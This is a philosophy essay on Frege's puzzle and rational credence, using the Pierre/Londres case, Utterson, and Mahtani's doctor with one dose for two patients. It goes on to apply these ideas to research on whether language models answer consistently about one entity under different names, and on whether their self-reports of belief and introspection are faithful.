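To check whether Pierre's credences are coherent, we can list the possibilities he can't rule out by reasoning, including some in which London and Londres are different cities. The last column gives his total winnings from the two tickets.

| Are Londres and London one city? | Is Londres pretty? | Is London pretty? | Pierre's credence | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
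| yes | yes | yes | 0.01 | −0.80 |
| yes | no | no | 0.01 | −0.80 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.08 | −0.80 |
| no | yes | no | 0.81 | +0.20 |
| no | no | yes | 0.01 | −1.80 |
| no | no | no | 0.08 | −0.80 |

The credences add up to 1. The three rows where Londres is pretty add up to 0.01 + 0.08 + 0.81 = 0.90, and the three where London is pretty add up to 0.01 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.10. So one assignment that obeys the laws of probability gives Pierre both of his credences, and in that sense he is coherent. The assignment also explains why he finds the pair of bets fair. He thinks he will probably win 0.20, but his expected gain equals his expected loss, since 0.81 × 0.20 = 0.18 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 1.80.

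His credence that there is only one city is 0.02. Suppose he now learns that Londres is London. Under the standard rule for responding to evidence, *conditionalization*, his new credence in a claim should be his old credence in it given what he has learned. He therefore discards the four rows with two cities and scales up the remaining two rows to add up to 1. Each had 0.01 out of 0.02, so each now has 0.5. His credence in "Londres est jolie" falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and his credence in "London is pretty" rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

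His new credence of 0.5 equals the average of his old credences only by coincidence. It is 0.5 because he thought a single pretty city exactly as likely as a single ugly one. If he had given these possibilities 0.015 and 0.005, he would have ended up at 0.75, and small changes to the other rows would have kept his original credences at 0.9 and 0.1.

The table also shows that Pierre would be incoherent if his credence that Londres is London were above 0.2. His credence that Londres is pretty and London isn't must be at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and that can only be true if there are two cities. Suppose his credence that there is one city were 0.5, and he also paid 0.50 for a ticket on "Londres is London". If there is one city, he wins 0.50 on the new ticket and loses 0.80 on the others. If there are two, he loses 0.50 on the new ticket and wins at most 0.20 on the others. He loses at least 0.30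 either way, and this time he could work that out without knowing whether the cities are the same. The reflection norm for full belief also separates inconsistencies he could find by reasoning alone from those he could not.

### Utterson's evidence

Chalmers argues that credences attach to sets of epistemically possible scenarios, which we can picture as groups of rows in Pierre's table. He argues against *referentialism*, the view that the objects and properties a belief is about determine what a person believes. The Russellian view is one version of referentialism. Much of Chalmers's argument concerns how people should respond to evidence.

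In *Probability and Propositions*, Chalmers uses the example of Utterson, a character in Robert Louis Stevenson's story about Jekyll and Hyde. Chalmers imagines that Utterson knows Dr Jekyll has a property P. One in ten people with P have schizophrenia, but nine in ten people with both P and another property, Q, have it. Utterson therefore has credence 0.1 that Jekyll has schizophrenia, and credence 0.9 that he has it given that he has Q. Then Utterson meets Mr Hyde and sees that Hyde has Q.

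Jekyll is Hyde, so for a referentialist the proposition that Hyde has Q is the same proposition as that Jekyll has Q. If credences attach to such propositions, then when Utterson learned that Hyde has Q, he learned that Jekyll has Q, and by conditionalization he should raise his credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia to 0.9. But he doesn't know that they are the same man, so nothing he has seen gives him a reason to change his mind about Jekyll.

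A referentialist might reply that Utterson's credence is 0.9 and he doesn't realise it, just as Lois Lane believes without realising it that Superman is Clark Kent. Chalmers answers that Lois accepts that proposition under some guise, but Utterson doesn't give his proposition a credence of 0.9 under any guise. He gives it 0.1 when he thinks of the man as Jekyll. When he thinks of him as Hyde, he gives it 0.2, because one in five people with Q have schizophrenia.

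Another reply is that probability theory applies only to ideal thinkers, who must already be certain of every logical truth and so perhaps must also know every true identity. Chalmers points out that Utterson could be a perfect reasoner and still not know that Jekyll is Hyde. Requiring thinkers to know every true identity would also make probability theory useless, because they would have no uncertainty to measure. Suppose we use "Fred" as a name for the truth value of "It will rain in Paris tomorrow". If it will rain, then "Fred is the value True" is a true identity. Anyone who knew every true identity would therefore know tomorrow's weather, and would know everything else in the same way.

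Scientists and scholars also collect evidence for identities. In the 1980s someone calling herself Wanda Tinasky wrote letters to newspapers in northern California, and many readers suspected that she was the novelist Thomas Pynchon. An English professor, Don Foster, later compared the letters with other texts and concluded that the author was a little-known poet called Tom Hawkins. In Chalmers's simplified version, Foster starts with credence 0.5 in each candidate, finds similarities that are 99 times as likely if Tinasky is Hawkins as if Tinasky is Pynchon, and ends with credence 0.99 in Hawkins. This looks like good reasoning, but if the proposition that Tinasky is Hawkins is just the proposition that Tinasky is Tinasky, Foster was certain of it before he saw any evidence.

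### Putting guises into the calculation

Braun (2016), in *The Objects of Belief and Credence*, replies that these objections resemble the older ones about belief, and that a referentialist can answer them by adapting the older replies. Those replies relied on guises, which raises the question of where guises should enter the theory of credence.

One option is to give Pierre a separate set of credences for each guise. Chalmers objects that people use what they know under one guise to revise their opinions under another, and separate sets don't determine how they should do this. Pierre's slight suspicion that Londres is London, for example, involves both guises.

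It works better to assign each degree of belief to a pair of a guise and a proposition. The proposition that London is pretty then gets 0.9 when paired with Pierre's French guise and 0.1 when paired with his English one, so no pair gets two numbers. According to Chalmers, in *Reply to David Braun's comments on "Probability and Propositions"*, Braun accepts such pairs for the purposes of a theory of rational credence.

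Chalmers and Braun therefore agree that credences attach to something finer than Russellian propositions. Braun still says the objects of belief are Russellian, because he uses "object of belief" for whatever the "that"-clause in a belief report stands for. Chalmers uses the phrase for whatever plays the main role in explaining rational thought, and he doubts that this difference is substantial.

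They also disagree about guises. Braun is sympathetic to the idea that guises are something like sentences in a language of thought, whereas Chalmers connects them with sets of scenarios. With sets, we can calculate many credences by addition. To find Pierre's credence that at least one of Londres and London is pretty, we add the four rows where this is so and get 0.91. If we only had a list of mental sentences with numbers attached, we would need further rules to get that answer.

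Chalmers doesn't treat this as a decisive objection, and a defender of mental sentences can answer it. We could let each row be a complete list of answers that Pierre can't rule out by reasoning, as the table in effect does. The arithmetic stays the same, and we don't have to assume scenarios that settle every detail of the world. Braun considers Chalmers's own theory more speculative than referentialism, and we don't need all of it to explain Pierre's bets.

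Fitts (2021), in *Can Bayesianism Solve Frege's Puzzle?*, doubts that probability adds anything to the dispute. Fitts argues that a credence function is an idealised model of a person, and that we can't infer the objects of someone's beliefs from the items in a model. If guises explain full belief well enough, a referentialist can match each item in Chalmers's model with a pair. Otherwise, referentialism already has a problem with full belief that doesn't depend on probability.

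Fitts is right that the table's success doesn't show that Pierre's beliefs are relations to sets of rows. But while Salmon can say that an ordinary belief report is true if the person accepts the proposition under some guise, no similar definition works for a report that Pierre's credence that London is pretty is 0.9.

### Williamson's pseudo-worlds

Williamson would let us use the table as long as we didn't treat it as an account of what the names mean. For him, the rows with two cities are impossible "pseudo-worlds", because London could not have been distinct from Londres. We can still pretend that the names are independent to see how things look to Pierre. For Peter, we would have to invent two names, "Paderewski₁" and "Paderewski₂". Lewis would describe the two-city rows as real possibilities in which the French were talking about Bristol, but the numbers are the same on either description.

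Williamson prefers to attach credences to coarse-grained events, except when he is modelling someone's confusion. Suppose a shipwrecked sailor is trying to keep track of the date. When he wakes up, his credence in "Today is my birthday" should match the credence he had last night in "Tomorrow will be my birthday", not the one he had then in "Today is my birthday". Similarly, a boy who relies on his mother for the date should match his credence in "Today is my birthday" to hers in "Today is your birthday". Both would end up with the wrong credence if credences simply followed sentences, or senses that work like sentences.

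These examples show that a theory of credence must track which person and day each thought is about. But the pairs do this too, since each contains a Russellian proposition as well as a guise. The sailor can keep the same proposition overnight while the guise changes.

Williamson also admits that it is very unclear how to find someone's credence in a coarse-grained proposition. Bets can't settle it, because whether people accept a bet depends on how it is described. Bets are also unreliable in other ways. Williamson imagines a member of a religious sect who is certain that betting is sinful. She would start betting only if she left the sect, and her credences would then be different, so we can't infer her current credences from the bets she would make.

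He replies that numerical credences are always a simplification, and that a simple model is often worth some loss of detail. That is reasonable when everyone knows who and what they are dealing with. But in Pierre's case, the model leaves out the difference that explains why he bought one ticket and sold the other.

### One dose and two patients

How we describe people can also affect decisions about their welfare. Mahtani (2024), in *The objects of credence*, argues that credences are about objects under *designators* (names, descriptions or other expressions that pick them out). She applied this idea to a principle in welfare economics in an earlier paper, *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* (2020).

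A person's *prospects* under a policy are their expected welfare, calculated with the decision-maker's credences. One policy is *ex ante Pareto superior* to another if everyone's prospects are at least as good under it and someone's are better. According to the ex ante Pareto principle, we should never choose a policy when an ex ante Pareto superior one is available.

Penelope, a doctor, is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, who have the same acute illness. She has one dose of medicine. The receptionist tells her that Ms Smith has arrived and that Ms Jones will be late. Penelope knows that these are her two patients but not which is which, so she has credence 0.5 that Ms Smith is Alice and 0.5 that Ms Smith is Belinda. A full dose would give either patient a welfare of 10, half a dose 4 and no dose 0. Penelope can give the whole dose to the first patient to arrive or split it between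 the two.

| Policy | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If Penelope thinks of her patients as Alice and Belinda, "first come, first served" is better for both, and under the principle she should not split the dose. If she thinks of them as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, splitting is better for one of them and neither policy is superior. Both pairs of names refer to the same two people, so the principle is incomplete until we say how to describe them.

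We could choose the most relevant descriptions, but Mahtani objects that this would itself be a moral choice, and the principle was supposed to rest only on concern for each person's prospects. She considers two other repairs, both based on the sets of designators that Penelope knows to pick out each patient exactly once. She argues that if a policy only has to be superior under *some* such set, the principle turns into a version of utilitarianism. She prefers to require that the policy be superior under *every* such set.

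Bovens (2024) objects that the stricter principle would block randomization as a fair way to allocate things. Suppose Penelope tosses a coin for the dose. Alice and Belinda each have prospects of 5, better than the 4 each would get from splitting it. But the same patients are also "the winner of the toss" and "the loser of the toss", with prospects of 10 and 0. Penelope can therefore no longer use the principle to argue that tossing the coin is better than splitting the dose, though the principle doesn't forbid the toss.

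Williamson sees it as an advantage of coarse-grained credences that they avoid Mahtani's problem. If credences are coarse-grained, each patient has a single prospect under each policy, however we describe the patient, and the original principle can stand. But suppose that Alice is Ms Smith. Her prospect under "first come, first served" is 5 if Penelope thinks of her as Alice and 10 if Penelope thinks of her as Ms Smith. To apply the principle, Penelope would need a single number to replace these two, and Williamson gives no way to find it.

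## Whether language models answer differently about one thing under different names

A *large language model* is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and with further training it can answer questions. Anyone can put a model in something like Pierre's position by asking it what sport Pelé played and then asking the same about Edson Arantes do Nascimento, his full name. Researchers have tested thousands of names this way, and the answers often change with the name. It is harder to tell why they change, and a model is in Pierre's position only if its answers change for the same reason as his.

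### Do a model's names stand for anything?

Pierre's two sentences conflict because "Londres" and "London" stand for the same city. If the names in a model's output stood for nothing, its answers about Pelé couldn't conflict, since they wouldn't be about anyone. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* describes a well-known reason to think these names stand for nothing. Bender and Koller, two critics of language models, imagined an octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. They argued that however well the octopus imitates them, it doesn't know what "coconut" means, because it can't connect the word with the world.

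Koch replies with Kripke's account of names, on which a speaker needs very little contact with a name's bearer to refer to them. Suppose Martha has lived for years on a remote island, and all she hears about Barack Obama comes from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. When she asks who Obama is, she is still asking about Obama, because the name reached her through a chain of speakers that goes back to him.

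According to Kripke, a speaker who joins such a chain must intend to use the name as the person she got it from did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new use. This looks like a problem for Koch, who assumes that language models have no mental states and so no intentions. Mallory had already objected that no intentional repetition connects a machine's output to the texts it learned from. Koch answers by separating learning a name from using it later. People mostly use names automatically, so later uses only require that the speaker does not intend to depart from the earlier use, and a system without intentions meets that condition. Learning a name requires something more, which ensures that the speaker's use will continue the earlier one. In people this is an intention, but Koch argues that a model's design can do the same job, because training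 makes the model use words as its training texts do.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* replies that this misdescribes training. The texts only supply data about which words tend to follow which, much as a shelf of philosophy books could supply data about how often philosophers use "and". Kant meant something by his sentences, but that doesn't affect the count, so the model doesn't join a chain of reference. The essay accepts that a model's output can nevertheless be true or false. A thermostat's display can be true, although the thermostat intends nothing, because its designers built it to show the temperature, and designers likewise build language models to give true answers. The essay relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence. It also concedes that the output would mean nothing if the people who wrote the training texts had not meant something by them.

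A comparison with photocopiers makes Koch's conclusion easier to accept. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine a page from a biography of Shakespeare blowing into a faulty photocopier. The name on the accidental copy still refers to the poet, because it has the right causal connection to a name the biographer wrote. They argue that a model's output can get its reference in a similar way, even in sentences nobody has written before. Names a model invents for something new are a harder case for them, since there is no earlier use to copy. That difficulty doesn't arise for Pelé's names or the others researchers have tested, because people were already using them.

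On any of these accounts, a model's answers can be true or false of Pelé, so they can also conflict. The accounts might still differ on what kind of conflict this is. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* suggests that a model treats names roughly as detailed descriptions. If so, its two names for Pelé could differ in content, and the Fregean answer to Kripke would apply more easily to the model than to Pierre.

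### Three reasons for a changed answer

Suppose that a model gives the right answer about "Pelé" and a wrong one about "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". There are at least three possible explanations:

- *Failed retrieval*: the longer name doesn't bring out the fact, and the model produces a likely-sounding guess.
- *Unrecognised identity*: the model has information under both names but treats them as names of two people.
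- *Unused identity*: the model says that the names belong to one man if someone asks, but this has no effect on its answer about his sport.

The model would have Pierre's excuse only in cases of unrecognised identity, where it doesn't link the two names to the same thing. In cases of failed retrieval, it is more like someone who doesn't recognise an abbreviation and guesses. Unused identity, where the model has the link but doesn't use it, resembles fragmentation, as in the case of the forgetful Pierre, who learned at school that the two names refer to one city. These labels describe patterns in a model's answers and leave open whether it has beliefs.

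None of the five studies below tested a frontier model of 2026. Most of the models they tested have at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models in the same family were often more consistent, so the failure rates may not apply to today's leading systems.

### Changing only the name

The cleanest tests keep the question in one language and change only the *surface form*, the string that names the person or thing. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) introduces the question set RedirectQA, which does this. Wikipedia redirects readers who look up "NYT" to its article on *The New York Times*, and its editors often label such redirects by type. Nishida and colleagues took 14,672 facts from the Wikidata database and used the redirects to find other names for the people and things in them, which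 gave 15,888 pairs of questions that differ only in the name. They tested 13 models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and one closed model, GPT-4o-mini.

A pair counted as consistent if the model was right under both names or wrong under both. All 13 models were sometimes inconsistent. The models did best with spelling variants, such as "J M Coetzee" without the full stops, and worst with alternative names and abbreviations. Initials like "NYT" were especially difficult. Results for common misspellings generally fell in between. A second wording of the questions gave much the same pattern.

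In a pilot study, one older model, Pythia-12B, was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. It was right only under Wikipedia's title in about 2,820 of these pairs, and only under the alternative name in 608. When it answered correctly under the title, it answered incorrectly under the alternative name about 40% of the time.

The measure misses some conflicts because it counts two different wrong answers as consistent. It also doesn't distinguish a conflict from a guess. Pythia-12B called David Guetta a DJ but called Jack Back, a pseudonym of Guetta's, an actor. It called Stan Coveleski a baseball player but called him an actor when his name was misspelled "Covaleski". "Actor" seems to be the model's default answer when it retrieves nothing about a name. If so, these answers show failed retrieval, not a mistaken belief about a second man.

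Nishida and colleagues also asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names stand for the same thing. It was right about 33% of the true pairs and 71% of the false ones. A program that said "no" to 70% of the questions at random would do almost as well. The result is hard to interpret. It might mean that the model often fails to recognise that two names stand for one thing, but Pythia has no special training in answering questions, and half of the false pairs were made by changing one letter in a name at random, which makes them hard to tell from ordinary misspellings. The researchers compared the results by type of name rather than by individual name, so we can't tell whether the names the model failed to match were the same ones under which it failed to recall the facts.

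Their analysis of the training data is some evidence against a separate mental file for every name. The total number of mentions of a person, under all their names, predicted accuracy, as did the frequency of the name in the question. If models stored facts separately under each name, only the frequency of the name in the question should matter. For Pythia-12B and alternative names, accuracy had a correlation of 0.146 with total mentions after controlling for the frequency of the particular name, and 0.064 with that name's frequency after controlling for total mentions. Learning about a person under one name therefore seems to help a model answer questions under another. The correlations are small, though, and errors in counting a particular name could make the total look more important than it is.

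### A foreign name in an English sentence

Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced the subject with its name in one of 52 other languages. They changed only the name because, in earlier studies that compared whole translated sentences, a change in the answer could have come from the rest of the sentence. Drawing on Frege's idea that what a sentence conveys depends on what its parts refer to, they reasoned that a consistent model should complete both sentences in the same way.

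The researchers compared each model's most likely completions of the two sentences, whether or not they were correct. The models were XLM-R, mT0, mT5 and Llama 3, with 0.3 billion to 10 billion parameters. Agreement was lower for languages unlike English. For XLM-R and Llama 3, agreement depended most on whether the language used the Latin script.

Ai and colleagues removed the subject to get a baseline. Across the model's layers, agreement for dissimilar languages such as Arabic and Tamil was close to this baseline. In those cases the foreign name seems to have contributed little more than a blank would, whereas Pierre has a definite opinion about the city he calls "Londres".

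Ai and colleagues also copied each model's internal activity in some layers from the English sentence into its processing of the mixed one. This raised agreement in the larger versions of XLM-R and mT0 and in the smaller Llama model, but had little effect on the others. The experiment shows that activity in those layers can affect consistency, but not that a model had connected the two names, because the copied activity came from a run in which it had read the English name.

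### Translating the name and recalling the fact

Correctly translating "Londres" as "London" in effect treats the two as names for the same city. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested whether models that can translate the names in a fact also recall the fact in both languages. They used 2,619 facts, 17 languages and 12 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. For each fact and each pair of languages, the model was asked to answer the question in both languages and to translate the subject and the answer in both directions.

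Across the 136 language pairs, success in translating a fact's subject correlated with agreement in recall at above 0.7 for the models studied. When all four translations of the names in a fact failed, models recalled the fact in both languages less than 10% of the time.

But successful translation was far from enough. The table gives approximate results for the largest model in each family. Liu and colleagues report the first and last columns, and the middle two follow from their average accuracies.

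| Model | Right in both languages | Right in only one | Wrong in both | At least one translation right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 64% | 18% | 18% | over 99% |
| LLaMA 8B | 60% | 22% | 18% | over 99% |
| Qwen 8B | 52% | 26% | 22% | 98% |
| OLMo 13B | 24% | 38% | 38% | 88% |

Gemma 12B was right in only one language in nearly a fifth of cases, although it almost always got at least one translation right. The test is too lenient to show that this is unused identity, because any one of the four translations is enough for the last column. A model that can translate "Paris" but not the Japanese name for France still counts. To measure unused identity, we would need the cases where the model translates the *subject* correctly and is still right in only one language. Even in some of those cases, the model may have retrieved the right answer but failed to write it in the language of the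 question.

Liu and colleagues then either replaced the subject of a non-English question with its English name or kept the original name and added the English one in brackets. They measured agreement among facts that the model got right in at least one of two languages. For LLaMA 8B, agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.80 with the English name alone and to 0.82 with both names. For OLMo 13B, which learned mostly from English text, it rose from 0.39 to 0.52 with the English name alone and to 0.55 with both.

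The prompt with both names resembles Pierre's coach ticket, which had "Londres" and "London" side by side. If the models had failed mainly because they didn't know that the two names referred to the same thing, this prompt should have helped much more than the one with only the English name. Yet most of the improvement came from the English name alone, which gives the model no information about the original name. Similarly, we could get Pierre to praise London by asking him in French, without removing his confusion. So the results fit failed retrieval better than unrecognised identity. The small additional gain from using both names may come from showing the model that they refer to the same thing, or just from keeping more of the original question.

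### Making the answers agree

von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared ways of training models to give the same answers in different languages. Their dataset has 58,807 facts, each with a multiple-choice question in 12 languages. Before this training, OLMo-2 7B was right in all 12 languages for only 1.7% of the test facts, and Qwen-2.5 7B for 5.3%. This is a very strict measure. A model that was right 90% of the time in each language would pass it for only 28% of facts if its errors were independent. The low scores also reflect ordinary ignorance, since the two models' average accuracy was only 47% and 54% even in the nine languages with the most available text.

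No method was best on every measure. Training on correct answers raised OLMo's accuracy by about four percentage points, but raised the share of facts it got right in all 12 languages by only 0.1 points. A method that aligns a model's preferences among answers in different languages raised this share by 4.7 points for OLMo and 6.5 for Qwen, but barely helped Qwen with questions without answer options. On those questions, Qwen improved most with a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and compares attempts across all 12 languages. Its accuracy rose by 9.4 points in the training languages and 8.2 in others.

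A model's answers may agree more often even if it hasn't recognized that the two names refer to one thing. Someone could make Pierre's opinions agree by showing him a French book of photographs of London slums. He would then say in both languages that the city is ugly, but he would still believe that London and Londres were two cities. A training method that rewards matching answers could have the same result.

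Disagreement does not always mean that something is wrong, either. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) studied questions that often have several correct answers, such as the nationality of a person with two passports. He repeatedly asked four models (Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick) the same questions in six languages and measured how far the answers differed between each pair of languages, on a scale where 0 means that the model gave each answer equally often in both. The average distance was 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish and 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. It was about 0.41 for questions about occupations but only 0.13 for questions about capitals, which usually have one right answer.

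If a model calls someone German in one language and American in another, both answers may be true. Manev was also trying to make Gemma answer English questions as it would answer them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian, not to make its answers about one fact consistent. Telling it to take the perspective of a person from the relevant culture worked best overall, ahead of changing its internal activity or training it further. Since an instruction was enough, the alternative answers must often have been available to the model already. This is another reason not to infer from a changed answer that a model takes one person for two.

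### A test that could find a Pierre

With real names, we rarely know what a model has read. An experimenter could avoid this problem by inventing a town with two names, say Velmar and Ostrey, and training three copies of one model on different documents:

- The first copy reads many documents that place Velmar on the coast. It meets "Ostrey" only in lists of names.
- The second copy reads that Velmar is on the coast and, in other documents, that Ostrey is far inland. Nothing it reads suggests that they are one town.
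- The third copy reads everything the second does, and also some documents which mention that "Ostrey" is the local name for Velmar.

The second copy has learned about the town the way Pierre learned about London. The experimenter would ask each copy, many times and in separate conversations, where Velmar is and where Ostrey is. She would also ask about a town whose name was not in its training, to see how it guesses. She would then ask whether Velmar is Ostrey, mixing in pairs of names that belong to different towns. In further conversations, she would ask whether Velmar is Ostrey before asking where the town is. Finally, she would tell the copy that Velmar is Ostrey before asking where it is.

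| | Failed retrieval | Unrecognised identity | Unused identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location under each name | definite for Velmar; for Ostrey, the same as for an unknown town | definite and conflicting | definite and conflicting |
| "Is Velmar Ostrey?" | yes or no | no | yes |
| Location, after the model has answered the question about identity | may improve for Ostrey | still conflicting | the model revises an answer or points out the conflict |
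| Location, after the experimenter states the identity | improves for Ostrey | the model revises an answer or points out the conflict | the model revises an answer or points out the conflict |

The third row separates Kripke's Pierre from the forgetful Pierre, who only needs a reminder. The experimenter should also state some false identities, such as that Velmar is a town that the model correctly locates elsewhere. If the model changes its answers just as readily, it is accepting whatever she says, and the last row is not evidence of what it lacked.

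Researchers could usefully ask the same questions about real names, starting with Jack Back, as long as they compare the answers name by name. If a model calls Jack Back an actor about as often as it calls an invented person an actor, it probably has no opinion about him. Some cases will fit two explanations. For example, a model may guess that Jack Back is an actor but answer, when asked, that he is David Guetta. Retrieval has then failed under that name, and the model has also not used an identity it can state.

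An experiment with invented towns could also test for Peter's confusion. RedirectQA leaves out alternative names that are also the main name of something else, and none of its questions treat one name as though it had two bearers. The experimenter could use "Velmar" in both sets of documents, describing a fishing port in one and a mining town in the other, without saying that they are the same place. If the model then gave conflicting answers depending on whether the conversation was about fish or coal, the spelling of the name could not explain the difference. The result might not apply to ordinary training, where most names appear in a much greater variety of texts.

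## What such cases show about an AI system's reports of its beliefs

The experiment with the invented town could produce a model that places Velmar on the coast and Ostrey far inland, although both are names for the same town. If someone asks this model about its beliefs, it may answer "I believe that Velmar is on the coast" and "I do not believe that Ostrey is on the coast". We have to know whether the model has beliefs before we can judge whether it has described itself correctly.

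### Crediting a model with beliefs

We can often find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside the model instead. Researchers do this with a *probe*, a small separate program that takes the model's internal activity while it processes a sentence and estimates whether the model treats the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein count the internal pattern that a probe finds as belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions:

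- *Accuracy*: on settled questions that the model should know about, the pattern mostly marks truths as true.
- *Coherence*: its verdicts are consistent, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and are the same for sentences with the same meaning.
- *Uniformity*: one way of reading the pattern works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on the pattern to produce its output.

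High accuracy on one set of sentences does not show that a probe tracks truth. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, and found that accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not". The probes had detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

On the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view, believing something means having enough of the dispositions we associate with believing it. Someone who believes that a town is on the coast will tend to say so, pack a swimsuit and be surprised to find no sea there. His full account includes dispositions to think and feel as well as to act, so applying it to a model's behaviour alone simplifies it. People who have only some of the relevant dispositions are in between believing and not believing. Pierre seems to be in this position, since he recommends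 Londres to his friends and never goes for a walk in London.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests a similar idea quantitatively. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the hidden werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments with unknown results. They asked 16 questions about each case, some requiring a probability and others a decision, such as a vote or a bet. If a model acts on a degree of belief, a single number for each case should predict all its answers. Smolin and Wilder inferred this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict. For the best models,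 a single stated probability predicted over 90% as well as all the other answers together. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept these results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

The model that treats Velmar and Ostrey as two towns seems to fail Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition. They want a probe to give the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", because both describe the same state of the world. "Velmar is on the coast" and "Ostrey is on the coast" also describe one state of the world. But Pierre would fail for the same reason, and so would every astronomer who didn't know that Hesperus was Phosphorus. Coherence comes in degrees, so missing a few identities wouldn't disqualify a model from having beliefs, but the condition would still lower its score for lacking geographical information, which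 has little to do with whether it has beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein worry about capriciousness. If a model accepted "Seven is larger than two" and rejected "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", we wouldn't know what to say it believed. But we can say what the model with two names for a town believes, at least if we report its beliefs under each name separately. A fairer condition, much like the reflection norm for people, would require the same verdict only on sentences whose equivalence the model could work out. A model would then fail if it affirmed that Velmar is Ostrey and still gave different verdicts after reflection, but not if it had no way of knowing that they were the same town.

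Smolin and Wilder's method could be used to distinguish a capricious model from a Pierre-like one, although none of their questions changed the name of the patient or player. Suppose that half of the 16 questions about a town's location used "Velmar" and half used "Ostrey". A single number would predict a Pierre-like model's answers badly, but two numbers, one for each name, would predict them well. The second number wouldn't help much with a model that answers at random. Smolin and Wilder tried using two numbers and detected no improvement, as we would expect when every question about a case describes it in the same way.

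### Accuracy and grounding

A model's statement about itself is a *faithful self-report* if the statement is accurate and the model makes it because the model is in the state described. This is close to Comșa and Shanahan's (2025) definition of an introspective report in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) instead call accuracy alone "faithfulness" and the causal condition "grounding", and keep "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and grounded.

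Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Other parts, such as the choice of a rhyme scheme, might loosely fit what happened inside the model. But the description as a whole most likely imitated the way human writers talk about their work. If so, even the accurate parts would not be based on what happened inside the model.

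Their other example involves *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. When run at a low temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro reported that its temperature was low, citing the consistency of its recent answers. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting affected the answers and the answers affected the report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, would not, because he requires the state to influence the report without passing through the model's own output, and here anyone who read that output could have drawn the same conclusion.

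The stricter requirement matters for reports of belief. Suppose a model guesses that Ostrey is inland, rereads its answer and reports that it believes Ostrey is inland. The report is based on what the model has written, so it would be the same whether the answer came from something the model had learned or from a guess.

### Planting a thought

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, checked the reports of the company's Claude models against internal states he had produced himself. He recorded a model's internal activity when it was asked to talk about a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern that roughly represented the concept. He added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. He counted a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't have learned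 of the thought by reading its own answer.

Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded about 20% of the time under the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general tendency to agree. In one failed trial, the pattern for "ocean" affected what the model wrote but not what it reported about itself: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

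So a model's report can sometimes depend on the state it describes. But noticing that an idea is unusually active is much simpler than noticing that one accepts a claim about a town, and the best models in Lindsey's tests missed most of the injected concepts. Lindsey also warns that even when a model names the right concept, the details it adds, such as how the injected thought felt, may be embellishment.

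### Acting on a state before being able to report it

Atkinson and colleagues studied states that a model acquires in training. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 characters, for example to pick a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character's hidden preferences were random weights on five features, such as price and noise. The training data contained choices but no statements of the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature.

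| | Choices follow the hidden weights | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training (checkpoint 1,000) | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later in training (checkpoint 3,000) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The numbers are correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match. At the earlier point, the model already chose well for the characters, but its account of how it chose was mostly wrong. Its accounts later became accurate without any training in giving them. A Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters learned to report accurately without this delay.

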